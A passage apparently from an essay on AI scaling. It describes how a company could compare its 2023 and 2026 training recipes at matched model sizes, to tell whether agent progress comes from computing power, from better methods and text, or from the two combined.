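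That plot still couldn't show what an old recipe would have achieved with today's computing. To find out, a company would have to train models with its 2023 and 2026 recipes at the same series of sizes, from small to nearly its largest. It should try each recipe with both the old and the new text, as Patel and Han did, then give every model the same range of reinforcement learning and test it on long computer tasks in the same harness. Training models with an outdated recipe at full size would be expensive. The company could save money by stopping at a hundredth of that size, but it would risk missing the gains that appear only at scale.

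Gundlach and colleagues' results make it more likely that the new recipe and today's computing would each bring a modest gain alone, and that most of the improvement comes from having both. The narrow view of scaling would instead be right about most of the progress if the old recipe came close to today's agents once it had today's computing. If the new recipe did nearly as well with the computing of 2023, most of the progress would be due to ideas and better text.
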